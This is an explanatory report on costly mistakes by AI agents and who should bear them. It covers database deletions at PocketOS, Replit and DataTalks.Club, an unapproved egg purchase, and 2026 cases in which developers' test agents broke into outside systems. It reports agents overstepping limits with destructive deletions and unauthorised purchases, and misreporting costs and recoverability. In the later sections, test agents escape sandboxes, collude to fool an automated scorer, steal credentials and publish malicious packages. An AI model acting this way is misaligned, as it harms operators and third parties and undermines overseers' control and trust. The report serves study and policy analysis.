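# Costly mistakes by autonomous AI agents and the case for regulating frontier AI developers

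## What is an agent mishap, and who is involved in one?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or making payments, with little step-by-step human approval. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and handle purchases. Some of these agents have deleted company databases or spent money that nobody approved, and in 2026 agents run by AI companies themselves broke into outside systems. Such events raise the question of who should pay for the damage. They also bear on a wider dispute over whether governments should regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, or rely on courts and on rules for the businesses that use agents.

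### How an agent acts

Experts have not agreed on a definition of an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, instead describes features that most agents share: they plan, make decisions and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets.

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that continues text. The model can only write, so other software has to turn its writing into action. In *How coding agents work*, the programmer Simon Willison calls this software the harness and explains that it first gives the model a list of tools and the format for requesting each one. If a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes a line that requests the weather tool for that city. The harness picks out the line, runs the lookup and adds the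 result to the text, and the model continues from there with another request or an answer. Because the model keeps no memory between turns, the harness has to supply the whole conversation each time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, likewise explains in its documentation, *How tool use works*, that the model never runs anything and that either the customer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out each request.

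If the tool issues refunds instead of looking up the weather, the same loop moves money. What the agent can reach depends on its credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems accept as proof of permission. An agent can damage a database's records only if its credentials let it write to them, not just read them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, advises that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

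IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how far it can choose its own steps. Autonomy ranges from a person approving every action to a person at most checking the records afterwards. The two call for different precautions. A model may fail to follow an instruction such as "do not delete anything", so IMDA advises businesses to block the deletion tool itself wherever they can.

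### What counts as a mishap

An agent mishap is a costly action by an AI agent that nobody who controls the agent intended. The agent may make a simple error, such as booking an appointment for the wrong date, or exceed its authority, such as by making a payment without the approval that company policy requires. It may also achieve its goal in a way its owner would not have allowed. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they force a restart.

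Ordinary software also fails in expensive ways, but Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that agents differ because the user chooses the goal and leaves the method to the system, so even a careful user cannot list beforehand everything the agent might do. They also doubt the comparison with an employee, because an agent can give a plausible explanation of a decision that need not reflect how it made the decision, and its tolerance for risk may differ from the user's in ways that are hard to spot.

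Misuse by a person falls outside the definition, because somebody intended the harm. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent that installs security patches to clean up the firewall logs as well, and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. Outsiders can misuse an agent indirectly by placing malicious instructions in data it is likely to take in, which NIST, the US standards agency, calls agent hijacking. In both cases there is a wrongdoer whom the victim can pursue, at least in principle, whereas a mishap involves only parties who were trying to get useful work done. The technical distinction is less clear, because excessive permissions make both hijacked and mistaken agents dangerous.

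A wrong answer that a human then acts on is not a mishap either. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recounts how Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The passenger lost money, but on tickets that the passenger, not the chatbot, had bought. Reed and colleagues see no change in who bears regulatory responsibility where AI only advises, because a human makes the final decision. They also warn that people may slide into rubber-stamping the AI's advice. The distinction between advising and acting then weakens, because a clerk who approves 300 payments in ten minutes, for example, has not really reviewed them. IMDA suggests that organisations watch for this by tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take over each decision.

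### The parties and what they control

Several companies are usually involved in one agent. The *model maker* controls the model's training, testing before release and built-in safeguards, and so influences how often errors occur in every product that uses the model. The *tool builder* builds the model into a product such as a coding assistant. It writes the harness, selects the tools and sets the defaults for when the agent must stop and ask. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of the case studies IMDA collected, reads files freely but by default needs a person's approval to edit a file or run a command.

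The *operator* is the business or person that deploys the agent, gives it access and instructions, and decides which jobs to hand over. Dayos, an automation company in Singapore, for example, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a human could realistically review it. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30% it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve, and it does not touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to live systems.

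An *infrastructure provider*, such as a cloud host, database service, or payment processor, runs the systems on which the agent acts. It controls what a credential permits on those systems, how many requests they accept, and whether a deletion or payment can be reversed. A *third party*, who controls none of these things, is someone whom the agent harms and who has no contract with the operator or the makers.

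One company can hold several of these positions. Some model makers build their own agent products, and a *developer-run agent* is one that the model maker also operates, for example in testing or research. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, counts a company as the deployer of its own system when the harm arises in a pre-release test. However, sources use "deployer" differently. In EU law it means the operator, while Reed and colleagues use it for the intermediate company that adapts a model for a particular purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) sets out the EU roles, and the table shows how these terms correspond.

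| Party | EU AI Act, per Gardhouse and colleagues | Reed and colleagues | IMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | provider of a general-purpose AI model | developer | model developer |
| Tool builder | AI system provider | deployer | system provider or app developer |
| Operator | deployer | user | deployer |
| Infrastructure provider | no separate role | no separate role | platform or tooling provider |
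| Third party | affected person | recipient (a term that also covers customers) | no separate role |

### The same error from five positions

Imagine an online shop that failed to send kettles to forty customers. The shop tells its customer-service agent to refund them. The agent searches the order database but reads the status column the wrong way round, and selects the 900 kettle orders that the shop did send or was about to send. It refunds $50 on each, $45,000 in all. Each refund automatically cancels the order's parcel if it is still in the warehouse. The forty customers with no kettle get no refund, other customers lose orders they wanted, and a self-employed courier booked by the shop's delivery contractor loses a day's work.

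To the model maker, this is one faulty database query among a vast number of good ones. Its staff never saw the shop's database and did not know that anyone would connect the model to this refund system. They could make such misreadings rarer for everybody, but they could not have set a refund limit for this shop. The tool builder's engineers would notice that their product let 900 payments go out in a row without a pause. The shop's manager knows that the instruction was clear, and may only now discover that the agent's key limited each refund but not the daily total. The payment processor received 900 valid requests under a valid key, with nothing to distinguish them from a genuine product recall, and the courier knows only that the job is gone.

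Each party can blame another with some justification. Reed and colleagues write that developers generally know their models' limitations but not the eventual uses, users know the uses but may not know the limitations, and no one in the chain has a complete picture. Gardhouse and colleagues add that some risks arise only once someone combines a model with particular tools and a particular working environment, so a developer cannot finish managing risk before release. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) connects this distance between developers and eventual uses with a general reluctance to hold the creators of general-purpose systems liable for harm further down the chain when those systems have substantial lawful uses.

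### Who suffers the loss

In the kettle case, the shop is both operator and victim, and it loses most of the money. Such an operator chose to use the agent and usually has a contract with the tool builder, so its chances of compensation depend heavily on what the contract promises and excludes. Individuals can be operators too. Haykel describes a journalist whose agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31.43 of the journalist's money on eggs without permission.

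The shop's customers did not choose the agent and may not have known the shop was using one. Their contract is with the shop, which owes them a kettle or a refund whatever went wrong inside its systems, so it is the obvious business for them to approach first.

Strangers such as the courier have no agreement with anyone who built or ran the agent. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a small real case in which an AI assistant booking gym classes for its user removed another customer from a waiting list. That customer had dealings with the gym, but not with the user or the assistant's makers. A business also has the least commercial reason to protect strangers, because they cannot take their custom elsewhere.

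### Lawsuits, deployment rules and frontier rules

After a harm, the victim can sue to shift the loss to someone responsible. Contract law governs claims between parties to an agreement. Tort law covers civil wrongs that do not depend on an agreement, and it has two main standards. *Negligence* makes a party liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while *strict liability* applies whether or not the party took reasonable care. A claimant suing the kettle shop for negligence would have to argue, for instance, that a careful shop would have capped the day's refunds. Under strict liability, the claimant would not need that argument. The courier would face a further obstacle in the *economic loss rule*, under which people usually cannot recover purely financial loss in tort if they have suffered no injury or damage to other property.

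It is still uncertain how courts will apply these ideas to agents. Haykel points out that without clear industry standards, judges have little to measure "reasonable care" against, and that long supply chains make it hard to establish who caused a harm and who could have foreseen it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a paper based on case studies of agent failures, says legal scholars have proposed two claims against developers, product liability for defective design and unjust enrichment, which would make companies give up profits they earned unfairly at others' expense. The paper also notes that no established doctrine yet covers autonomous agent failures.

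A *deployment rule* legally requires those who put agents to use to take precautions before anything goes wrong, such as limiting access, keeping backups or obtaining human approval for certain actions. IMDA already recommends approval before irreversible steps, such as permanent deletions and payments, and a legislature could make that a legal requirement. Some proposals regulate the agent product itself. According to Senator Warner's office, the *AI AGENT Act*, a US bill, would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to act with a duty of loyalty to their users. These requirements apply to the agent regardless of which company trained its model, so the bill is closer to deployment rules than to regulation of frontier developers.

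A *frontier rule* legally requires developers of the most capable models to take steps such as testing, reporting incidents or getting approval before release. The EU's AI Act has such rules for developers of models that pose what it calls systemic risk, and they can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the code requires developers to test how a model behaves inside an agent that uses tools over many steps, and to assess four named risks, including loss of control. A developer that finds the risk unacceptable must restrict or withhold the release.

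A mishap can lead to any of these responses because it rarely has one cause. The kettle refunds happened because a model misread a column, a product allowed a long run of payments without a check, and a key had no daily limit. Fixing any one of these would have prevented much or all of the loss. The shop's lawyers would look for a company that broke a promise or failed to take care. A regulator who kept finding keys without limits would have reason to write a deployment rule. If the same misreading turned up in thousands of businesses that shared a model, attention would shift to the company that trained it. Responsibility is easier to assign when the developer runs the agent itself, because it can't blame a careless customer if the agent harms a stranger.

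## What costly mistakes have customers' agents made?

Businesses and individuals have lost data and money through mistakes by agents that they chose and ran themselves. Data deletions are the best documented of these mistakes because several victims published detailed accounts. Unapproved purchases are harder to reconstruct because a bank sees only part of what happened, and so are outages at large companies, which can keep their investigations private.

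### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms handle reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it was using the agent built into Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it kept its data with Railway, a cloud host. PocketOS was the operator, Cursor the tool builder, Anthropic the model maker and Railway the infrastructure provider.

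On Friday 24 April the agent deleted the company's live database and its backups. The company's founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* on X the next day. The post gives enough detail to ask who could have prevented the loss at each step.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the software where mistakes should not reach customers. When it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it didn't stop to ask. Anthropic could have made this less likely through training, and Cursor could have made the agent stop for approval. Crane points out that Cursor advertised guardrails in its documentation against commands that could destroy live systems.

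The agent was also working under written safety rules, but the one on destructive actions that it quoted afterwards was narrower than some coverage implied. It prohibited destructive or irreversible commands in *git*, the program developers use to track versions of their code. The deletion did not go through git, so the rule did not literally cover it. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, summarises the rule as a general ban on destructive commands. Better wording might have helped, though Crane concludes that instructions in a prompt are only advisory and that the systems the agent calls must enforce the limits.

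The agent quoted the rule in a long written apology, which many news reports called a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that AI systems generate such text from patterns in their training data and the conversation so far. The apology is therefore poor evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

To carry out the deletion, the agent needed a credential that Railway would accept. It found one, an API token, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The company could have kept the token somewhere the agent could not read, and Cursor could have limited the agent's search to files the task required. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known how much the token could do.

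Crane and Railway disagree about why the token could do so much. Crane says that every Railway token gives full control and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. In Railway's published reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists four kinds of access, from a whole account down to a single project and environment, and says PocketOS's token had the broadest. Any customer can check this list against the tokens Railway offers. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Railway's list also has no ordinary token for a single kind of operation, such as managing domains, so even a token limited to the live site might have been able to delete the site's data.

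With the token, the agent sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Railway waited 48 hours before erasing anything when a person clicked delete on its dashboard, but it carried out requests sent by software at once. Railway could have prevented the loss by applying the same delay to software requests. Cursor could have held the command until somebody approved it, and PocketOS could have required approval. Cursor offered a Plan Mode that keeps the agent from changing anything until the user agrees, although Crane notes that in December 2025 a Cursor employee had acknowledged a critical bug in its enforcement.

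The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, as its documentation disclosed. Railway could have stored them elsewhere. PocketOS could also have kept a recent copy with another provider, but the newest backup it could find was three months old.

On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, though the payment processor was still billing them. The drivers were third parties because they had booked only with the rental firms.

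Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacting Crane, who announced the recovery on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site. A Railway employee told Chandler that much of the delay arose because a support engineer believed somebody was already working on the case. The rental firms therefore lost their weekend partly because of a help-desk misunderstanding that no improvement to the model would have prevented.

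Railway now delays all deletions, including those of backups, by 48 hours, however they are requested. It also promised to make clearer what each token allows. But Cooper described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when the data was restored, and Leib had asked both for comment. Crane consulted lawyers and criticised Cursor and Railway at length, but left the model maker's responsibility for a later post. He told Leib that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI.

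In *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, Priebe (2026), a lawyer at the US firm Seyfarth Shaw, blames four failures: a credential with too much power, a deletion without confirmation, backups stored beside the data, and no human approval for irreversible steps. All four occurred, and the model maker was responsible for none. Priebe compares the agent to an unsupervised contractor taking a foolish shortcut on a Friday afternoon, but that comparison does not clear the agent. A contractor who searched a client's files for a key and used it to erase a database nobody had mentioned would share the blame with the client who left the key there.

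### Replit and DataTalks.Club

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database, Fortune reported. The deletion happened during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. The agent was under instructions to leave the database alone but was still able to delete it. Replit could have removed that ability on its own, because it controlled both the agent's tools and the platform for building and running the software. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable.

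Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and got the data back, according to *Remediation*, Vanlightly's essay on recovering from agent errors. An operator who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. Vanlightly argues that an agent that misunderstands a system is badly placed to repair it, so recovery tools should work without the agent's help.

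The DataTalks.Club deletion began with a shortcut taken by Alexey Grigorev, who runs a platform for online data courses. On 26 February 2026, he was using Anthropic's Claude Code agent to move another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he managed his servers with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform relies on a *state file*, a list of what it has already built. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev added that website to the course platform's Terraform setup, although Claude advised him to keep the two separate.

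Grigorev had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to build duplicates. He noticed, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old files across, and the agent replaced the current state file with the old one. The agent then proposed Terraform's "destroy" command as a cleaner way to finish the job. That command removes everything in the state file, which now listed the whole course platform. Grigorev read the proposal, found it logical and let the agent run the command.

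The database was deleted, along with the automatic snapshots meant to protect it. Grigorev paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. AWS then found a snapshot that wasn't visible in his account. One table in the restored database held 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev calls the incident his fault. He had overruled good advice from the agent and approved the command that destroyed the database. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, also notes that Claude Code can be set to ask before acting. But the agent made its own error when it replaced the state file and then treated the result as a list of duplicates.

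| Case | Loss | Recovery | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies | Lemkin recovered the data himself | Replit separated test databases from live ones, improved rollback and began building a planning-only mode |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | 2.5 years of coursework, the servers and all visible snapshots | AWS restored a hidden snapshot after 24 hours | Grigorev added independent backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection, and stopped letting agents run commands |
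| PocketOS, April 2026 | Live database and the backups stored with it | Railway restored the data from its own copies within about two days | Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software |

All three operators recovered their data, but none could count on doing so at the time. The agent had told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, and Crane and Grigorev depended on copies held by their cloud hosts that they could not see. The lasting harm was therefore mostly downtime and labour. Crane expected the billing records alone to take weeks to sort out, and no published account estimates the value of the bookings that rental firms lost or mishandled that weekend.

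The fixes all limit what an agent can reach or make its actions easier to undo, and none required a better model. Grigorev kept the same model but took away the agent's permission to execute commands and write files, which would have prevented the deletion. Chandler's observation that Grigorev's precautions involved no change to the agent is therefore true only of the model inside it.

Such fixes work for databases because somebody can keep a second copy. Vanlightly points out that other actions can be reversed only in part or not at all. Someone who has read an email sent to them by mistake still knows what it said, and a mistaken trade may set off others before anyone notices.

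### Purchases nobody approved

The clearest account of an agent spending money without permission is The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), which describes the egg purchase mentioned earlier. The columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs that a shop could deliver. He logged in to grocery delivery services so the agent could search them. This also gave it access to the credit cards saved there, which he did not think about at the time.

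Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. It then moved to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. A tip, a priority fee, delivery, service charges and a bag made up the rest of the $31.43 bill. Fowler learned of the purchase from a credit card alert. The agent made three mistakes: it bought eggs when he had asked only for a search, it chose eggs that cost more than twice as much as the first ones, and it reported the total as $19.68.

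OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and it told the newspaper that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. OpenAI had built both the model and the tool, so it had no other supplier to blame. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests.

Larger losses may follow as agents gain access to bank accounts. Bonk (2026), in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*, cites sources at several banks who indicated that agents had acted independently of their users' instructions. This allegation is more serious than the purchase of a dozen eggs, but it is also vaguer. A bank may regard an agent as unauthorised even if a customer willingly gave it a password, and the customer may have approved only some of its actions.

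Banks have trouble separating these possibilities. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), which covers a banking conference in November, explains that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. For example, Fowler's order came through his own account, with his saved card, for delivery to his own address, so it would have looked to the card issuer like any other grocery order. His instruction to search and not buy existed only in a conversation with Operator.

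Payment companies are trying to preserve that missing evidence. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records the information each participant in a transaction received. In a dispute, these records could show whether the shopper approved a particular item and price. The records alone do not stop an unapproved purchase or get the money back.

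For now the shopper often bears the loss. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, Aaron Painter of Nametag explains that banks hold customers responsible for purchases made by an AI they authorised to act. The article likens this to handing a credit card to somebody who then buys the wrong thing. It names American Express as the only card provider that offered protection against incorrect AI purchases. Painter advises letting agents only read financial accounts, or giving them a separate account with a small balance. A separate account would not have stopped Operator from buying the eggs, but it would have limited the loss from a larger purchase.

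### Errors at scale

A single mistake can do a lot of damage when an agent repeats it over many items before anyone looks. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and moved the files one at a time to the nonexistent folder. Each move destroyed a file. The agent then treated the empty original folder as a sign of success. A person moving the files by hand would probably have noticed the problem after one or two files.

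Newer agents still make errors of this kind. In September 2026, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a deletion to which an automatic switch to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, may have contributed. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a victim outside the software business, who also lost a year of lecture notes. Personal files can be harder to recover than a company's cloud database because, unless the owner has arranged a backup, there may be no provider with a hidden copy.

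A mistake can also become expensive because many people rely on the affected system. The best-known example is an AWS interruption in mid-December 2025. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* relays a Financial Times report, based on four unnamed people, that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed the use of Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. One of these sources said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper's sources said Kiro had chosen to delete and re-create the environment.

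Amazon rejects that explanation. It attributes the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident entirely false.

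Much of the disagreement is about which cause to blame. Faulty access controls allowed Kiro to do the damage, but Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro made the change. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the same environment, but an engineer might have been much less likely to choose deletion as a repair, and Amazon offers no evidence on that point. Amazon also sells Kiro, which gives it a commercial reason to blame the settings, while readers cannot assess the newspaper's unnamed sources. Amazon's remedy was to require that a colleague review access to live systems, which suggests that it saw the missing human check as part of the problem.

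A second dispute followed in March 2026, after a series of outages on Amazon's shopping website and app. Nolan reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times at first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents. According to CNBC, somebody removed the reference before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was unrelated to AI. It said its systems had let a user's error spread further than they should have. The public evidence does not show whether the reference was removed to hide the cause or to correct a mistaken first draft.

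These outages may not have been agent mishaps, because an AI-assisted change can be either code that an agent wrote and deployed by itself or code that an engineer read, approved and deployed. In the second case a human made the final decision, at least formally. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they had essentially stopped reviewing the code. If that is common, much of this approval is the rubber-stamping described earlier.

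### How often do agents make costly mistakes?

The broadest count comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Chandler reports that the centre identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI agent or bot took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions, or more than 100 a month. The figure shows that unrequested actions extend beyond a few famous stories. However, it doesn't measure costly mistakes, because it can include deceptive answers that cost nobody anything and leaves out honest errors in requested tasks, which can be ruinous. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks that agents performed over the same months. If that number grew quickly, reported cases could rise while each task became safer.

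Companies that sell software services have published figures on a related problem, flawed code. Nolan cites CodeRabbit, a code review company, which analyzed 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many issues in those written with AI as in those written by people. Apiiro, a security firm, found about ten times as many security problems in the work of developers who used AI as in that of developers who didn't. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, nearly 30% of senior engineers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior engineers.

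CodeRabbit and Apiiro both benefit if customers worry about AI-written code, and models have improved a great deal since 2025. More importantly, a flaw in a proposed change causes harm only if reviewers miss it. David Loker of CodeRabbit told Nolan about code from an AI assistant that looked valid but would have crashed the company's live database if anyone had installed it. A rise in such flaws makes more work for reviewers even when they catch them all.

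There is even less data on cost. Fowler lost $31.43, and Grigorev's cloud bill rose by about a tenth. Crane mentions an earlier deletion of a website's content system that cost $57,000. These events are too different for an average to be a useful estimate of what a typical mishap costs.

Many mishaps probably never become public. AWS did not publish its internal report on the December interruption, and outsiders learned of Kiro's role only because employees spoke to a newspaper. A firm that deletes its own data and recovers it within hours has little reason to tell its customers. Unapproved purchases can escape notice even within a bank, because they resemble approved ones. Small losses are especially likely to go unrecorded. The egg purchase became known around the world because the buyer was a newspaper columnist, and most people who find an unexpected $31 charge cannot publicize it so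 widely. Near misses like Loker's are usually not reported publicly either.

Other factors make mishaps look more frequent or more serious than they are. A story about a nine-second deletion and a written confession spreads easily, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. An operator who has set up an agent carelessly may prefer to say it went rogue. Repeated coverage can make one event look like several, although the AI Incident Database groups the reports on PocketOS under a single incident. Journalists working quickly can also confuse the companies involved. Leib describes Cursor as Railway's product, which would make Railway responsible for both companies' decisions.

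Accounts of an agent's mistake can overstate the loss even after the data has been recovered. Crane wrote his post while the data was still missing. A week after its return, Chandler's article still described the rental firms as facing significant gaps, although it also quoted Railway saying that it had restored the data. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents in which an AI system writes the summaries. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* lists significant data loss and omits the recovery, which the AI Incident Database mentions. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* also omits the restoration of Grigorev's database. A researcher who estimated losses from those two entries would count both databases as destroyed, although their owners had them back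 within days.

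## What happened when AI companies' own agents harmed outsiders?

The people who lost most in the customer cases had usually chosen the agent themselves. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents they were running for their own purposes, mostly in tests, had got into outside organisations' systems.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its live infrastructure. It did not know which model powered the agents, but five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own.

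OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. To measure their full ability, it had switched off safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. The agents were supposed to stay in sealed environments with no direct internet access. OpenAI explains in its technical report that on 8 July they began escaping through a flaw in an internal service. They then found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and used these, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, to break in.

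OpenAI at first said that the agents wanted the solutions to the test. It also let three outside researchers, two from the AI evaluation group METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises studying the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of those that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in to help the other agents cheat. The break-in was a mishap because nobody at OpenAI intended it, but the agents had not simply misread an instruction.

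Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They obtained credentials for its live systems and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

During the attack, agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI. They used one account to relay traffic and prepare attacks, stored data in another and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI's technical report also describes agents taking over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, although Modal's own platform was not compromised.

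On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems and four days after Hugging Face went public. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure set off an alert, and the resulting investigation found stolen Hugging Face credentials. In its first announcement, OpenAI credited its security team with discovering the activity internally, but Hugging Face had already stopped the attack by then.

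OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving notes for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. A security alert followed on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. In early July agents overloaded the internal service until it failed, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it. The company took the service offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

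### What the published numbers count

News reports give the size of the attack on Hugging Face as 700 agents, 1,200 agents or 17,600 actions. Wijk and colleagues counted agents, meaning separate running copies of a model, each with its own test task. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. Roughly 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

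Hugging Face's figure of 17,600 counts the individual steps it recovered from the attackers' logs. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the daily totals add up to 17,613, which Hugging Face grouped into roughly 6,280 clusters. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so the count is a much better measure of the agents' effort than of what they achieved. Accounts also differ on how long the attack lasted, because the recovered activity spans about four and a half days but only two and a half of them inside Hugging Face's systems.

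### Anthropic's unauthorized access cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organisations. The models' task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not have to break out of their test environment to reach the internet.

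In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. The model eventually recognised that the system was real in all four runs, but it never stopped for that reason.

Another model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. The model had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' date showed the year as 2026. The third model, an internal research version,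 scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

SecurityWeek reports an older case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January 2026. The July review had left out a batch of records and so missed this case. Anthropic found the record in August while gathering material for METR, which is investigating the incidents, and disclosed the case in September.

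In July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their makers intend). By 9 September, it had identified two recurring problems in the models themselves. They tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. The later explanation is more convincing, because a badly configured network explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it carried on after recognising that the company was real.

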